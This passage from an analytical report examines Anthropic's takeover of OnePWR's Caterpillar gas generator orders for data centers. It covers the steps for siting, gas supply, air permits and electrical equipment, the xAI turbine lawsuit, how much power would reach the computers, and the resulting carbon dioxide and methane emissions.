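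Creed said in August that none of Caterpillar's customers was slowing down and that they would take more machines if Caterpillar could make them. This is good evidence about demand over the next year or two but weaker evidence about 2030, because customers can change their plans. If they do, Caterpillar has some protection, because its oil and gas backlog has nearly doubled in a year and it expects servicing the engines it sells now to bring in more work after 2030.

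Some doubt that AI companies will keep spending at this rate. Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings* noted in August that a prominent short seller had bet that Caterpillar's share price would fall. Morningstar remained optimistic and raised its estimate of the shares' value. Even Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who expect on-site power to grow quickly, see a risk that turbine orders have reached a temporary peak.

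Demand for on-site power is especially sensitive to a slowdown in data center growth because on-site power fills the gap between what data centers need and what the grid can supply. Suppose the US adds 84 GW of data centers in 2030 and the grid can supply 20 GW of that. The other 64 GW needs its own generators. If data centers grow only half as fast, the US adds 42 GW and 22 GW needs generators, so demand for on-site power falls by 66 percent.

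The newest engine plans alone could then meet that 22 GW of demand. Caterpillar's latest increase, its 10 MW engine and INNIO's expansion add about 23 GW a year. Some of those engines will go to mines, pipelines and backup power, but turbines and fuel cells would also compete to meet the demand. In SemiAnalysis's main forecast, however, manufacturers could sell everything they plan to make.

The grid could also catch up faster than expected. Many of the turbines utilities have ordered will arrive around 2030 and add to the grid's supply. Data centers that get a grid connection may then keep their engines only for backup, or sell them, which would put used machines on the market just as new factories reach full output.

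Large turbines will probably remain scarce into the early 2030s, because most of the orders come from customers other than data centers. Engines are more likely to become easy to get before 2030, because their makers are expanding faster and depend more on AI companies, and new suppliers can enter the market more easily. Anthropic's generators should all arrive by the autumn of 2028, before most of this new manufacturing capacity is in full use. If a glut follows, Anthropic will still have used the generators during the shortage, but it won't be able to sell them for as much.

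### Does taking over orders add to supply?

Anthropic's purchase changed who will receive 1.7 GW of generators but did not change how many Caterpillar makes. Without the deal, someone else would probably have used the same machines, so by getting them sooner, Anthropic may have made another buyer wait longer.

The takeover could still lead to more electricity in the next few years, even with the same number of machines. Some of OnePWR's generators may have sat in storage for lack of money or a site. If Anthropic can start running them sooner, the deal will ease the shortage a little.

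High resale prices can also encourage manufacturers to expand. A developer is more willing to order early if it knows it can sell the order later, and those early orders give manufacturers a reason to build factories. Manufacturers can also see from resale prices how much buyers will pay for faster delivery, and so charge more for new slots. GE Vernova's higher prices for reserved turbines fit this explanation, although they could also result from strong demand alone.

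This effect is probably weak in Anthropic's case. The premium on a resold order goes to the seller, so OnePWR's profit does not pay for a new factory. Caterpillar justified its April expansion by citing its own backlog and its customers' forecasts, five months before Anthropic took over the orders. Most of the engines from that expansion will come too late to shorten the current queue.

Resale can also mislead manufacturers about demand. A speculator's order looks much like one from a company that needs the power, so if speculators hold many of the slots, manufacturers may add too much factory capacity. Deposits cover some of that risk, but a factory operates for much longer than it takes to fill the orders that justified building it.

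## What has to happen before the generators supply electricity

Anthropic has not disclosed where it will use the generators. Stan reported on 8 November that the location was unknown, and no later report has named one. The generators can't supply electricity until they have a site with a gas supply and an air permit.

The software developer Reece (2026) speculated on his blog that the generators might go to Hubbard, a small Texas town where a data center for Anthropic is under construction. That is plausible, but the Nexus campus there, presumably the same project, has not contracted enough gas even for the engines it has already ordered, so more engines would not help it much.

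Anthropic could also choose a remote site, or several sites. Chris Crosby of the data center company Compass told Heatmap that the big campuses planned with their own power supply are mostly for training AI models. Training doesn't have to happen near customers, so such a campus can go wherever land and gas are cheap.

State law limits where Anthropic can use the generators. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which Hong quoted, that on-site power is feasible only in some jurisdictions. Many states let only the local utility sell electricity, although a company can usually generate power for its own use. By owning the generators, Anthropic may therefore be able to use them in some states where OnePWR could not have sold it the electricity.

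### The remaining steps

The durations below are rough estimates for a large US project. Anthropic has not published a schedule.

| Step | Typical duration | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Find and secure a site | 3 to 12 months | Nothing |
| Connect to a gas pipeline | 1 to 2 years, or 3 to 4 if the main pipeline needs expanding | A site |
| Get an air permit | A few months for a small plant, 9 to 18 for a large one | A site and a design |
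| Get transformers and switchgear | 1 to 3 years | A design |
| Build foundations | 6 to 12 months | Usually the air permit |
| Install and test the first group of generators | 2 to 4 months | All of the above |

Once it has a site and a design, Anthropic can arrange the gas, apply for an air permit and order electrical equipment at the same time. Work on the generators' foundations usually can't start until the permit is issued, because federal law forbids a company to start building a major source of air pollution without one. The data center itself can often be built in the meantime.

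### Gas supply

At 1.4 GW of output, the generators would burn about 290 million cubic feet of gas a day. If a large pipeline with spare capacity runs nearby, the pipeline company can build a branch line to the site. A line that stays within Texas needs no federal certificate, which can save a year or more.

A data center also needs firm capacity, meaning the right to move gas through the pipeline even when demand is high. Interruptible capacity is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it off on the coldest days. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, many power plants shut down partly because they could not get gas. An off-grid data center that lost its gas supply would have no other supply unless it stored fuel on site.

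Anthropic discussed these problems in a section of its S-1 called "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) interprets Anthropic's main concern as pipeline capacity rather than gas supply. On-site generation is possible only in some places, so Anthropic expects data centers in those places to compete for the same pipelines.

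A rough calculation supports that reading. If the generators average 1.3 GW over the year, they will use about 100 million MMBtu of gas (an MMBtu is a million British thermal units, the unit used to price US gas). At $3 per MMBtu, the fuel costs $300 million a year, and each $1 rise in the price adds $100 million. The computers could bring in billions of dollars, so a pipeline that opens a year late would cost far more than a year of expensive gas.

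EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic faces the same price risk at some of its other planned sites, where fuel costs are passed through to it, although its filing does not connect these sites to OnePWR.

### Air permits and nitrogen oxides

A gas flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog in sunlight. Manufacturers reduce them by mixing extra air with the gas, which cools the flame. A plant can then remove about 90 percent of what remains with selective catalytic reduction. This process mixes the exhaust with ammonia or urea and passes it over a catalyst, which turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A second catalyst reduces the carbon monoxide and formaldehyde that engines also emit.

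Large engines without the ammonia system typically emit around 0.7 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At an average of 1.3 GW, Anthropic's generators would emit about 8,800 US tons a year, or 880 tons with the system. Both figures are well above the 250 tons a year at which engines and simple turbines generally count as a major source under federal rules, so Anthropic would need the slower kind of permit, which requires a detailed review of the controls and the effect on local air. The limits are stricter in areas that already have too much smog.

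If Anthropic split the machines among five or more sites, each site might stay below 250 tons. That could save months on permits if the other pollutants also stayed under their limits, but each site would need its own gas connection.

Texas has been willing to approve very large gas plants. In early 2026 it gave Pacifico Energy an air permit for 7.65 GW of gas generation at GW Ranch, an off-grid project in West Texas. But neighbors can ask for a formal hearing on a major permit, which may add six months or more. Reece also said that permits could delay the OnePWR machines. In a 2025 policy report, Anthropic asked the federal government to speed up permits for geothermal, natural gas and nuclear power.

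### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

The best-known dispute over gas power for AI is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary over turbines that power the Colossus 2 data center. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that the companies installed turbines without air permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW.

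The NAACP says these turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of over 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde. The larger figure may cover more turbines. With ammonia systems, Anthropic's generators would emit about half the NAACP's figure while producing more than twice as much electricity as the 27 turbines could.

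xAI's defense is that it did what the state told it. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator informed the company that the turbines would not need permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that the court did not have to follow it, and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She also rejected xAI's argument that the Constitution forbids citizen suits, in which private groups enforce the Clean Air Act themselves.

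The federal government has taken xAI's side. On 19 October the same court refused to let the Justice Department end the case but allowed it to take part, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). xAI has asked a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on its Grok model, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

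The case is therefore going ahead, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost $45 million, or up to about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately.

For Anthropic, this is mainly a warning against using trailer-mounted generators, which Caterpillar sells, to avoid a permit. A company that does so can no longer rely on a state regulator's approval to protect it from a lawsuit. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the NAACP, calls citizen suits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. Judge Brown's rulings do not bind courts in Texas, but the Fifth Circuit also covers Texas, so its decision on citizen suits would apply to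 a plant there.

In addition to complaints about pollution, the plant faces a proposed class action from Southaven residents over its noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Several hundred engines would also be loud without good enclosures and silencers, which is another reason to choose a remote site.

### Electrical equipment, foundations and testing

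Each generator needs switchgear, which connects it to the rest of the plant and cuts it off if something goes wrong. Transformers then raise or lower the voltage. If the site has a grid connection, it also needs a substation. According to Hong, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that all this equipment can take years to get, and that manufacturers face tariffs, higher prices and limited capacity.

OnePWR had transformers and switchgear in stock in February, but it is unclear whether the deal included them. If it did, Anthropic may have avoided one of the longest waits; otherwise it could have generators it can't connect. Whoever does the construction will also need enough electricians, who are in short supply wherever several data centers are being built at once.

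The foundations are simpler, but each engine weighs tens of tons and vibrates constantly, so it needs a thick concrete base. The builders also have to install gas pipes, cooling systems, exhaust stacks and any catalysts.

Engineers then test the generators individually, in groups and finally as a complete plant. They use load banks, which are large electric heaters, to imitate the data center's demand. They also shut down generators on purpose to see whether the others take over. AI training is hard for a small off-grid plant to supply because thousands of chips can start or stop working at the same moment, changing demand by many megawatts within seconds. Engines can't respond that fast, so the plant will probably need batteries.

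The data center can start using the first group of generators while workers install the rest. If the order is for 680 engines, Caterpillar would deliver an average of six or seven a week over two years. A team that installs and tests ten a week could keep up.

### Could the site use up the time saved?

Suppose Anthropic secures an undeveloped site in January 2027 and applies for a major air permit in April. The permit takes a year and the foundations then take six months, so the site is ready in October 2028. By then nearly all the engines will have arrived. The team installs ten a week and finishes in early 2030, with the average engine starting around June 2029.

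Generators newly ordered in September 2026 would have arrived between the autumn of 2028 and the autumn of 2030, about two years later than OnePWR's. The average engine would have started around October 2029. Taking over the orders would then have saved about four months instead of two years. A larger installation team could recover some of the lost time, but a contested permit or a late pipeline could eliminate the remaining four-month saving.

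If Anthropic already has a site with gas and a permit, the first engines could run in 2027 and Anthropic would keep most of the two years. The purchase makes much more sense in that case, so Anthropic or one of its partners probably had at least one site in mind when it signed.

### How much power would reach the computers?

If the plant holds one unit in six in reserve, the 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity can supply about 1.4 GW. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment use part of that. If they add 20 percent to the computers' own demand, about 1.2 GW reaches the computers:

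**1.7 GW × 5/6 ÷ 1.2 = 1.18 GW**

The reserve and the overhead are both assumptions, and the table shows how much other assumptions would change the result. The result is close to the 1.1 GW implied by the margin at OpenAI's Texas campus.

| Units in reserve | Overhead of 10% | Overhead of 20% | Overhead of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.39 GW | 1.28 GW | 1.18 GW |
| One in six | 1.29 GW | 1.18 GW | 1.09 GW |
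| One in four | 1.16 GW | 1.06 GW | 0.98 GW |

How many spare generators a plant needs depends on which machines it uses. Suppose each unit is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 45 turbines, seven of them spares, the plant would fall short of full supply for about 14 hours a year. With 680 engines, an average of 34 would be out of service, and more than 60 would almost never be out at once. So an engine plant could cover breakdowns by keeping about one engine in eleven as a spare.

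But spare engines don't help if a gas shortage or a fault in the control system stops every engine at once. Hot weather also reduces output, especially from turbines, just when the data center needs the most cooling. A grid connection would help with all of these problems. With the grid as its reserve, Anthropic could run every generator and power about 1.4 GW of computers.

### Carbon dioxide

Yearly emissions depend on how much electricity the generators make, how much gas they need for it and how much carbon the gas contains. If engines average 1.3 GW, a little over 90 percent of the usable output, they would emit:

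**1.3 million kW × 8,760 hours × 2.6 kWh of gas per kWh of electricity × 0.18 kg of CO2 per kWh of gas = 5.3 million tonnes**

(The 2.6 corresponds to an efficiency of about 43 percent by the usual measure for engines, which leaves out the heat in the exhaust's water vapor.)

The other rows in the table use the same method. All but the last two assume the same output.

| Use | CO2 per year, million tonnes |
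|---|---|
| Engines as the main supply | 5.3 |
| 38 MW turbines, 40% efficient | 5.7 |
| Smaller turbines, 33% efficient | 6.9 |
| A large plant that also uses exhaust heat, 60% efficient | 3.8 |
| Engines, with wind and solar supplying 40% of the electricity | 3.2 |
| Engines as backup, 200 hours a year at 1.4 GW | 0.1 |

Engines also let some methane through unburned. At a typical 3 grams per kilowatt-hour, the methane released each year would cause as much warming over 100 years as another million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Turbines emit very little methane, so the larger ones may do less climate damage than engines even though they burn more gas. Neither figure includes leaks from wells and pipelines.

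*How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, estimates that electricity for Anthropic's US data centers will cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2028. Its middle estimate is 32 million, about as much as all power plants in California emit. The group counts 2.5 GW of on-site gas power at Anthropic's known sites and says 80 percent of it will be engines and simple turbines. The OnePWR generators have no known site, so they could add to that 2.5 GW.

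Whether on-site gas is worse for the climate than grid power depends on which power plants would otherwise supply the data center. Generating a kilowatt-hour causes about 0.35 kg of emissions on average on the US grid and about 0.47 kg in a gas engine, a third more. But the Better Data Center Project argues that when a new data center joins the grid, existing gas and coal plants run harder to supply it, because wind and solar farms are already producing all they can. If so, the engines may be no worse than the grid.

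This view is reasonable for the next few years but less so for the long run. If utilities meet new demand by building wind and solar farms, grid power will get cleaner, while a gas engine will emit about as much in 2045 as in 2028. Carbon capture could reduce the engine's emissions, and OnePWR had planned a project that included it, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's plant will use it.

### Objections and replies

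Critics of on-site gas worry more about total emissions than about any one plant. A few proposed Texas data center projects would emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year combined, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026). Anthropic's generators would add about 5 percent to that. The Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas plants across the country.

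Anthropic's generators would use only about 0.25 percent of US gas production. If developers built all 177 GW and ran it as heavily, the plants would use about a quarter of current production, and everyone who heats with gas would probably pay more. Developers will cancel many of these projects, but even a third of them would add a lot of demand for gas.

The main argument for on-site power is speed, since a grid connection can take years. On-site power also puts less strain on the grid. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes it as a response to a shortage of power, and its lawyers Garbien, Pogue and colleagues (2025) add in *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* that it protects the owner from swings in electricity prices. But gas generators expose the owner to swings in gas prices instead.

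In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. It also said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, try to bring new power plants online to match their electricity use, and reduce that use when demand peaks. The pledge applies directly to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic wrote only that it was exploring what more it could do.

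The OnePWR generators would help Anthropic keep this promise, because an off-grid data center needs no grid upgrades and takes no power from other customers. But they are not really new supply, because Anthropic took over existing orders. The promise also does not cover household gas bills.

Anthropic has made no comparable promise about emissions. It says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its energy mix, but the Better Data Center Project found disclosed renewable commitments only in Norway and Canada. Worland (2026) noted in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic relies on gas for its expansion but that the company says little about what that means for the climate.

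Anthropic could supplement gas with wind, solar and batteries at a windy or sunny site. Google and Intersect are building a campus in the Texas Panhandle that combines a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, batteries and gas, according to *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026). Quick-starting engines would suit such a mix well, and would save fuel whenever they stood idle.

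Supporters of on-site gas also argue that it is temporary, because the generators can become backup once the grid connection is ready. That change would cut emissions at the site by about 98 percent, as the table shows, but power plants elsewhere would have to supply the electricity. According to SemiAnalysis, Texas is working on rules that would let large customers combine their own generation with grid power.

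However, Anthropic would have a financial reason to keep the engines running. Once it has paid for them, each kilowatt-hour costs about 2.6 cents in gas, at $3 per MMBtu, and perhaps another cent in maintenance. Grid power for large customers in Texas often costs more. The engines are most likely to become backup if gas gets expensive, the air permit limits their hours, or Anthropic decides that lower emissions are worth the extra cost.
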